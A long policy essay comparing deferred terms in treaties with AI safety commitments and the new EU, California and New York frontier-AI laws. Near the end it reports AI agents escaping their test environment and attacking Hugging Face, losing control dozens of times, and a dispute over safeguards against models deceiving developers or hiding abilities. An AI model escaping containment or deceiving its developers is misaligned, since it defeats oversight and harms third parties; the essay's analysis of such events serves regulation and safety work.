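The comparison changes if the owner would refuse any limit today, even a provisional one, because the council can then choose only between deferral and no agreement. The town will go without a limit this year in either case, so even a small chance of success makes deferral worthwhile, provided that the talks take little time and money. Defenders of the summits can fairly make this argument about governments that would have refused to sign a firm text. But an unfinished agreement can do harm if people mistake it for a finished one. If the council drops its plan for a local pollution law because the owner has promised to talk, the town may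 be worse off than if he had refused to talk.

### Does agreement get harder with time?

The illustration depends on p, which may fall during the wait. Early on, nobody knows whose products a limit would affect, so everyone has some reason to choose a fair one. As the industry grows, more money is at stake and companies learn which of them the limit would constrain. Those companies, and the governments that depend on them for jobs or military advantage, then have a strong reason to resist.

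Politicians have agreed to rules that they would have resisted had they foreseen the effects. In Taiwan in the 1990s, the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on the president's power because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. Ginsburg and Dixon recount that it won the presidency in 2000 and was then hampered by the limits it had demanded. If the parties had put off the question until after that election, the DPP would presumably have opposed the limits. Ginsburg and Dixon use the case to show how easily drafters make mistakes, but it also shows that people can find it easier to agree when they don't know who will gain.

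xAI's removal of thresholds that its newest model had exceeded fits the argument, though it is one company revising its own document, and governments might behave differently.

Waiting can also make agreement easier. Some parties will learn that a limit would hardly affect them and drop their objections. Better tests can settle disputes about facts, and a serious accident could persuade governments that had seen no urgency. While a danger still seems remote, the parties might find it easy to agree on a limit, but they are under little pressure to do so and can easily postpone negotiations.

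The rule for making the later decision probably matters more than the parties' general willingness to agree. Suppose 28 parties must all consent, as in Seoul, and each is 98% likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is then about 57%. If growing commercial stakes lower each party's chance of consenting to 95%, the overall chance falls to about 24%, below the 30% needed to justify waiting in the illustration. These numbers are only rough because real governments influence one another, but a small increase in reluctance can block an agreement that needs everyone's consent. If a simple majority could decide, the same increase would make almost no difference.

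The argument against waiting is therefore strong when every party keeps a veto and there is no default term. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, give a similar warning about courts that put off politically dangerous rulings. Deferral has helped some successful constitutional courts, but it needs the right conditions and sometimes only postpones an unavoidable conflict.

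Once a provisional limit is in place, a company or government that discovers it will be constrained can't use its veto to remove the limit, and has to persuade the others to loosen it. But the veto also protects a limit that turns out to be too lax, because anyone who benefits from it can block a stricter one.

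## How have other treaties fared that left their terms for later?

Governments often sign a treaty on a general aim and negotiate the details later. International lawyers call one version of this a framework convention, which sets out broad duties and leaves specific limits to later agreements, usually known as protocols. The record is mixed. Governments soon filled the main gaps in the ozone and nuclear non-proliferation treaties. They took longer over the Paris climate agreement and are still negotiating part of the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. They have never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons, or on emergency safeguards for trade in services, although the trade treaty set a deadline for the safeguards.

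### Ozone: a limit in thirty months

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They set no limit on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals scientists most suspected of damaging it. Negotiators had tried to agree on a limit but failed. The United States and several allies wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, a use they had already restricted at home, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity, as it already did.

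In a resolution passed alongside the convention, governments asked the UN Environment Programme to convene a working group on CFCs and then a conference to adopt a protocol, in 1987 if possible. They also urged one another to control emissions in the meantime, but did not require it.

Countries met the deadline by agreeing the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

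Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. This made the danger much harder to ignore, but researchers had not yet established what caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The governments agreed to limit CFCs despite the incomplete evidence and gave themselves a way to tighten the limit. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half of consumption of the controlled chemicals could change the reductions for everyone. In 1990, they agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

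The industry also made agreement easier. Fairly few chemical companies produced CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, publicly supported international limits in 1986. It expected to be able to develop substitutes, and limits that applied only in the United States would have helped its foreign competitors.

### Nuclear safeguards: one model, many signatures

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that show whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Article III left the terms to agreements between these countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was already inspecting some nuclear facilities. The article required talks to start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force or, for countries that joined later, by the day they joined. Each agreement had to take effect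 within 18 months of the start of talks.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970. A committee at the IAEA finished a model safeguards agreement a year later, and Finland's agreement, the first based on that model, took effect in February 1972. Most countries then made their own agreements with the agency, so one country's delay didn't hold up the others.

Many countries were slow to bring into force the safeguards agreements that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 and should have had an agreement in force by June 1987, but it took until April 1992. The treaty set no specific penalty for missing the deadline, but it forbade members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards covered the material. A government that wanted to buy a reactor therefore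 had a reason to cooperate.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed no inspections on either of them. That must have made it easier for them to support strict terms. The terms still proved too weak. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light in 1991. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model protocol that gave inspectors stronger powers in countries that chose to accept it.

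### The Paris rulebook and its carbon markets

The Paris Agreement of 2015 left open how countries would count their emissions, report their progress and trade credits for emission cuts. Governments assigned the drafting of these rules to a new working group and to the standing committees of the older UN climate treaty, which has a permanent secretariat. They later set a 2018 deadline and met it for most of the rules at a conference in Katowice, Poland.

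The carbon-market rules took three years longer, and governments did not finish the remaining details until 2024. They disagreed mainly about double counting. If one country pays another to cut emissions, both may want to count the cut towards their targets, and some governments resisted a strict rule against this. Some also wanted to keep using credits from an earlier scheme. Countries knew which credits they held or hoped to sell, so they could work out what each proposed rule would cost them.

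The delay did limited damage because the rest of the agreement did not depend on carbon markets. Countries could set targets and prepare their reports while the argument continued.

### The missing annex on pandemics

The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025 without its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

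The Assembly set up an intergovernmental working group to draft the annex, told it to treat the annex as a priority, and expected the result in May 2026 (WHO, 2026). It also gave its members a strong reason to finish. The agreement will open for signature only once the Assembly has adopted the annex, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, so no country can join yet.

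The working group still did not finish the annex on time. "We are not there yet," said Tovar da Silva Nunes, a Brazilian ambassador who helps to chair the group, in a WHO statement. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* reported from the Assembly that all the member states supported an extension. The new deadline is the Assembly of May 2027, or a special session in 2026 "if possible", according to the working group's report, as quoted by the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation for developing countries.

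The group met again in July, September and November. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negotiators in September were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, whom an advisory group would report to, and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft definition covered any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency, but left open how to assess that risk and whether to add a list of examples. The ministers in Seoul faced a similar problem in deciding when a model's capabilities become a severe risk.

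The November session also ended without an annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, reports progress and a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027.

Some delegations told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. Chronicle.lu's *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen Sharing Dispute* reported that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged them to hurry because the next pandemic was "a matter of when, not if". During the delay, countries have only older rules, such as the International Health Regulations, and whatever arrangements they make with one another.

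Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* attributes part of the trouble to the main agreement, in which governments made no firm promises to share intellectual property, technology and know-how. The same dispute therefore came back in the talks on the annex. The article also notes that the United States left the WHO in January 2026 and that critical data can travel outside the PABS system. Countries that can get the data in other ways have less need to compromise.

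### Fifty years without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all biological weapons but includes no formal way to check whether anyone is making them. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes an arrangement based on self-policing. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or take its evidence to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did.

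An anthrax outbreak in 1979 showed how little this could settle. It happened near an illegal Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that offensive weapons work had taken place in the city, but Russian diplomats still repeated the story about the meat in the verification talks that followed.

Those talks took a long time to begin. In 1991, the United States blocked formal negotiations, arguing that no international body could verify compliance, and agreed only to a technical study. The Clinton administration had similar doubts but thought that more openness about biological work might still deter cheating. In 1994, the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol.

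The group's mandate was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", and to draft proposals for the members to consider (Dando and Whitby, 2025). Thirty years later, the ministers in Seoul chose a similar formula. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* points out that the mandate had no end date, although the group set itself a target of 2001, according to Frontline's *Verification woes*.

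#### The collapse of 2001

Unlike the ministers in Seoul, the Ad Hoc Group produced a complete draft. In April 2001, its chairman proposed a compromise text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists the text's main elements: compulsory declarations of the facilities easiest to misuse, consultations about those declarations, randomly chosen visits to check them, and investigations of suspected violations. At a meeting that July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries active in the negotiations supported the text as a basis for a final agreement.

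The United States then rejected the protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the country could not support the text "even with changes", as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The American government argued in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Mahley also argued that a country could hide a weapons programme in facilities it did not have to declare.

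Most countries saw no point in continuing without the United States. They could not agree on a report of their work because they disagreed about whether it should blame the Americans. In December, the United States proposed formally ending the Ad Hoc Group, barely an hour before the end of a three-week conference, according to Frontline. The Arms Control Association reported that no other country supported the proposal.

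Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. To get everyone's consent, the 1994 mandate combined incompatible aims. Western countries wanted checks on compliance, Russia wanted new definitions, and many developing countries wanted technical aid and fewer export controls. Each group could block a protocol until it got its way. Ward also believes that some members, above all Russia, were violating the convention.

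This is a serious argument, since supporting a text as a basis for agreement is much easier than signing it. But the United States ended the talks before anyone could find out whether the other countries would have compromised. American officials disagreed about how much the change of president had mattered. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the protocol.

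#### When an exact threshold is a loophole

A Russian proposal shows that precise terms can weaken a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording is vague, but it lets inspectors and governments ask what a laboratory is for. Russia wanted to define more than a dozen of the convention's terms and set threshold quantities for pathogens, so that a facility holding less than the threshold would count as compliant.

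Ward argues that these thresholds would have created "safe harbors" for weapons work. A small sample of a pathogen can start a weapons programme, because the organism multiplies. A member of the Canadian delegation asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention only because it did not know what the words meant.

#### Another attempt

At a conference in 2022, the convention's members set up a new working group on seven subjects, including verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, said this had broken a 21-year deadlock. The older mandate still formally exists, since the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that the new group does not "supersede, supplant or change it".

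By late August 2026, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the new group's draft report. The figure comes from CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, who has followed the convention's meetings for two decades. This agreement is provisional, because the group works by consensus and members can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if they do not agree on the whole text. Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the main objectors in recent sessions. The United States has raised questions about whether any future verification arrangements should be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that governments remain deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology.

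The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and Bencini has warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspections, as the draft would instead set up another working group on verification. Negotiators spent part of August deciding what that new group should be allowed to discuss.

Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, so he does not consider it a failure. A clear ban can influence governments even when nobody can check whether they comply. But the Soviet programme shows that a determined government could break the ban for years and deny doing so.

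### Trade in services: a deadline that settled nothing

The World Trade Organization's services treaty, known as the GATS, had a deadline, which the other treaties often lacked. Its members were to negotiate on emergency safeguards, which let a country temporarily restrict imports when a surge in foreign competition hurts a domestic industry. For example, a country that had opened its market to foreign banks might limit their new branches for a few years if its own banks began to fail.

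Under Article X in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the results of negotiations "shall enter into effect" within three years of the agreement taking effect, by the start of 1998. This deadline was binding and applied to the finished rules, not a draft.

WTO members missed the deadline and kept extending it. Third World Network's *GATS Council extends time for safeguards agreement* reported that in March 2002 they gave themselves two more years. When that time ran out, they stopped setting a calendar date. According to the WTO's *Annual Report of the Council for Trade in Services* (2004), the results would take effect no later than those of the round of services negotiations then under way. Members never completed that round, so the new deadline never arrived. The EU has since acknowledged, in a paper on reforming the WTO, that the negotiating rounds planned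 after 1995 "did not materialise".

According to Marconini (2005), in *Emergency Safeguard Measures in the GATS*, the members disagreed about what they had promised. Some noted that Article X calls for negotiations on "the question of" safeguards, and argued that members could decide to have none. Others replied that the results could not enter into effect unless they contained a rule. The text set a deadline but did not define what members had to deliver by then.

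The provisional rule did not help either. For the first three years, a country with an urgent reason could start to withdraw from a commitment earlier than usual, but that right expired on the day of the deadline. Countries then had only the treaty's ordinary procedure, which lets a member withdraw a commitment but may require it to compensate the trading partners it affects. Members that opposed safeguards could accept this indefinitely, while those that wanted them had lost their temporary concession and had nothing to bargain with.

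Marconini, who favours safeguards, complains that supporters of a mechanism for services had to prove in advance that it was both necessary and workable. Governments had never set such a test for trade in goods, where they adopted a safeguard rule first and improved it over decades. Marconini doubts that the goods rule would have passed the same scrutiny. In December 2003, services negotiators were still debating a hypothetical emergency put forward by a group of South-East Asian countries.

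Marconini thought a common proposal from a significant group of countries might revive the GATS talks on an emergency safeguard. Eight South-East Asian countries later submitted one, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *ASEAN tables emergency safeguard proposal in GATS talks*, but no agreement followed. In *Emergency safeguard*, a 2012 thesis at the London School of Economics, Yazdani found the question still open after more than fifteen years, and members have not settled it since.

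UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that the treaty's drafters turned three unresolved questions into mandates for later talks. The safeguards mandate set a deadline for results, the government procurement mandate set only a date for starting talks, and the subsidies mandate left the timetable to a future work programme. The same countries discussed all three in the same working party, and UNCTAD reported no concrete results on any of them. The deadline made members meet and explain their delays, but it doesn't seem to have brought them closer to a rule.

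### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Open term | Date | Drafter | Rule in the meantime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on CFCs | 1987, if possible | Working group under the UN Environment Programme | Non-binding appeal to control emissions | Agreed in 30 months and later tightened |
| Nuclear safeguards | 18 months from the start of each country's talks | IAEA committee | Older safeguards at some facilities | Model agreed in a year, though many countries signed late |
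| Paris rulebook | 2018 | Working group and standing committees | National targets without full common rules | Mostly agreed in three years, carbon markets in six to nine |
| Pandemic annex | May 2026, now May 2027 | WHO working group | Older health rules, with the new agreement closed to signature | Still under negotiation |
| Verification of the biological weapons ban | None in the treaty or the 1994 mandate | Ad Hoc Group, then a new working group | The ban, consultations and complaints to the Security Council | No agreement |
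| Emergency safeguards in services | Three years, then repeated extensions | WTO working party | Early withdrawal, then the ordinary procedure | No agreement |

Governments appointed a drafter in all six cases, so the lack of one can't explain why two of them failed. The biological weapons talks failed even though the negotiators had a full text. A drafter may still be necessary, and the ministers in Seoul did not name one, so their plan for thresholds lacked something that both failed efforts had.

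Having a permanent institution also only partly explains which treaties later settled their terms. The IAEA already had inspectors and experience when it wrote its model agreement, and the climate secretariat kept the Paris talks going after two failed attempts. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable organisation. But the WTO had staff, regular meetings and a working party for safeguards, and its members still kept disagreeing.

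Alarming events seem to help start negotiations more than they help finish them. The ozone hole probably hastened the Montreal Protocol. Revelations about Iraqi and Soviet biological weapons helped start the verification talks of the 1990s, but those talks collapsed. Even after the COVID-19 pandemic, countries have not agreed on an annex on sharing pathogens.

The interests of powerful countries fit the results much better. The United States wanted limits on CFCs and, like the Soviet Union, nuclear safeguards. It rejected the biological weapons protocol, which would have opened its companies and biodefence laboratories to visits. American support is not always essential. Governments agreed on most of the Paris rulebook in 2018, while the United States was preparing to leave the agreement. But countries can set climate targets without the United States, whereas few wanted biological inspections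 that did not cover it.

Whether the parties could do without an agreement also matters. DuPont faced the prospect of stricter American rules if international talks failed, and a country without nuclear safeguards could have trouble buying a reactor. By contrast, a government with a secret biological weapons programme was better off without inspections, and opponents of services safeguards already had the outcome they wanted. The Pandemic Agreement is harder to judge, because countries that want the agreement need the annex, but those content with the present arrangements lose little by waiting.

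Requiring consensus makes such resistance more powerful, but countries can still agree, as they did on the Paris rules, which also needed consensus. Nuclear safeguards largely avoided the problem because a country could conclude an agreement with the IAEA while its neighbours were still negotiating theirs.

Finally, some limits are easier to check than others. Governments can count tonnes of CFCs from a few factories, and inspectors can weigh uranium. Biological research is harder to check because it takes place in many laboratories, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. CFCs were also easier to give up because companies could use substitutes in refrigerators. Frontier AI has few leading producers, as CFCs did, but its dangerous abilities are more like those in biology, hard to measure and often useful for legitimate work.

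### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two successes, two partial successes and two failures can't show how often governments settle deferred terms, because these six well-known treaties cover very different subjects and were chosen to illustrate different outcomes. Estimating a fair success rate would take a survey like Ginsburg and Dixon's of constitutions, one that lists treaties that left a term open and records what became of each. Six cases are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. In the ozone talks, for example, the small number of producers, the likelihood of substitutes and American support all favored agreement.

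All six are also binding treaties, unlike the summit texts. Even after a missed deadline, a treaty's members have a legal duty that others can invoke at its regular meetings. The failure of Article X suggests that legal force is not enough to settle an open term, but the summits would probably find the task harder without it. On the other hand, governments may accept a provisional limit in a voluntary text that they would refuse in a treaty.

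A systematic study of flexible wording, published by Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram in 2016, supports some of this caution. They studied the Paris Principles, a non-binding international text from 1991 on how countries should design their national human rights institutions, and compared 22 institutional safeguards across 107 of these institutions. The principles recommend some safeguards in firm language and others in flexible language. Governments had had unusually little opportunity to soften the provisions they disliked, so it is less likely that the firm provisions were simply the easy ones.

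Governments followed the firm provisions much more often than the flexible ones. This shows that governments can take a non-binding text seriously when it is clear what they are supposed to do. However, the study concerns wording rather than missing terms, and human rights institutions are very different from AI models. In Seoul, the ministers wrote their plan for thresholds almost entirely in flexible language.

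## Have laws supplied the missing terms?

Under laws passed by the European Union, California and New York, the largest AI developers are becoming legally required to write the safety frameworks they once promised voluntarily. The laws supply much of what the Seoul commitments lacked, especially deadlines, penalties and an outside body to judge compliance. None of them defines how much risk is too much. The EU can reject the level of risk a company accepts, while California and New York mostly check whether the company follows its own rules.

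### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are as capable as the most advanced ones and could do large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users.

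Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't specify how far to reduce a risk. Legislators left that kind of detail to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July, late but before the August cutoff. The ministers in Seoul had put off a similar question without naming anyone to draft an answer or providing a fallback.

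In the code's chapter on safety and security, companies promise to write a Safety and Security Framework that covers at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, a company must define measurable levels of risk and explain which it would accept. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before release, it normally has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and bring in independent evaluators. The company can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

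These terms would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. They require outside testing, with exceptions, and set a deadline for the report. But the report goes to a regulator, and companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and no major Chinese developer was among the initial signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Mistral signed the code but never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. If it has a model with systemic risk, it now owes the AI Office a framework, though the public may never see the full text.

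The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

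### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but finds that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently.

The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. It must explain, among other things, its approach to setting thresholds, using outside evaluators and managing the risks of models it uses only internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish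 the new version and a justification. Today, Google DeepMind would have to give its reasons for an edit like its deletion of "2x" from a threshold, if the edit counted as material.

SB 53 also fills some of the gaps that Google's critics ran into. A company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. In that report, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. To "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That exception is unlikely to cover a release to hundreds of millions of users, even if the company calls it "experimental".

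Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

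The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred companies from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban and closely follows California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, while the final version uses California's revenue test.

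Some differences remain. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The final version reduced the civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced them yet.

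Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

#### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national policy to replace state laws like these. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon after a White House executive order aimed at curbing such laws (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive Order*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the president's National Policy Framework for AI also calls for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development. The firm thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a legal challenge.

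An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) advised California on how to carry it out and suggested that the state's experience could inform federal policy. The administration has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026.

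SB 53 offers a less drastic way to combine state and federal rules. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter. Companies could then avoid having to report the same incident under two systems.

### Who chooses the limit?

The table shows what each law adds to the six parts of an operational term.

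| Part | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely as in California |
| What | Keep risks at a level the company can justify as acceptable | Publish a framework and comply with it | Largely as in California |
| Measured how | By the company's tests, normally with outside evaluators | By the company's own methods | By the company's own methods |
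| By when | Model report normally due before release | Report due by release; incidents within 15 days | Report due by release; incidents within 72 hours |
| Judged by whom | The Commission | The attorney general and the courts | State authorities and the courts |
| With what consequence | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | From $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

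The American laws are strongest on the last three parts. On the "what", they hold a company accountable for following its framework but let the company decide what the framework permits.

Suppose two large developers in California each have a model that can help a beginner make a nerve agent. The first company promises in its framework never to release such a model, while the second promises only to "consider additional safeguards". Both discuss the danger at a meeting and then release their models. The first company has broken the law because it broke its own rule. The second has probably complied, since it did consider additional safeguards, even though its model is just as dangerous to the public.

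A penalty for breaking promises therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring companies to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks and by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can still publish a framework that is honest and weak. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

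SB 53 does put numbers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through the model giving expert-level help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition sets how severe a disaster must be for the law to cover it, but not how likely one may be before a company has to stop. Most of the companies' frameworks also lack that figure.

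The EU goes further because the Commission can judge the framework itself. The second company in the example would have to explain to the AI Office why it considers help with a nerve agent acceptable, and the Commission could order it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The EU hasn't set a numerical limit either, but the Commission could create a common minimum by rejecting weak frameworks. That would take years of consistent decisions, and the Commission has had these powers for only four months.

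Supporters of the American approach think it is too early for lawmakers to set limits. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too soon may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that later laws will need, and write that it should not be the last step.

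This is a better argument for deferral than governments had in Seoul, because the law produces some of the missing evidence in the meantime. But the argument depends on the state receiving reports of important incidents, and one large incident in 2026 fell outside the reporting rules.

### Two early tests in California

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its framework. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing the coding model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

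OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It admitted that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. It relied on indirect tests and its own staff's judgement, and concluded that the model fell short. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

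As in the dispute over Gemini, a company and its critics read the same promise differently. This time the promise was legally binding, and the attorney general could investigate and ask a court to decide what it meant. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a court did hear the case, it would still have to apply the rule OpenAI had written. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law required very little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

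#### The Hugging Face attack

The second, much more serious test came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told the company.

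*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches, shows why. Stolen or altered model weights count only if someone dies or is injured, and the same is true of a loss of control. The third branch requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a minimum of more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion fits none of the first three branches, and whether it fits the fourth is debatable.

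A public authority might well want to know about a near miss before anyone is hurt. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposed amendment is fairly narrow and closely fitted to the hack that had just happened. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, went further and told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that he vetoed in 2024.

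Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the office of the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The office sued on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the case shows that a company's public statements about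 safety can expose it to a lawsuit under a general law, even when a specialised law doesn't require it to report an incident.

### A threshold that models can slip under

SB 53 defines a frontier model by an exact number, 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, rather than deferring the definition, but that number is becoming outdated as the technology changes. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier.

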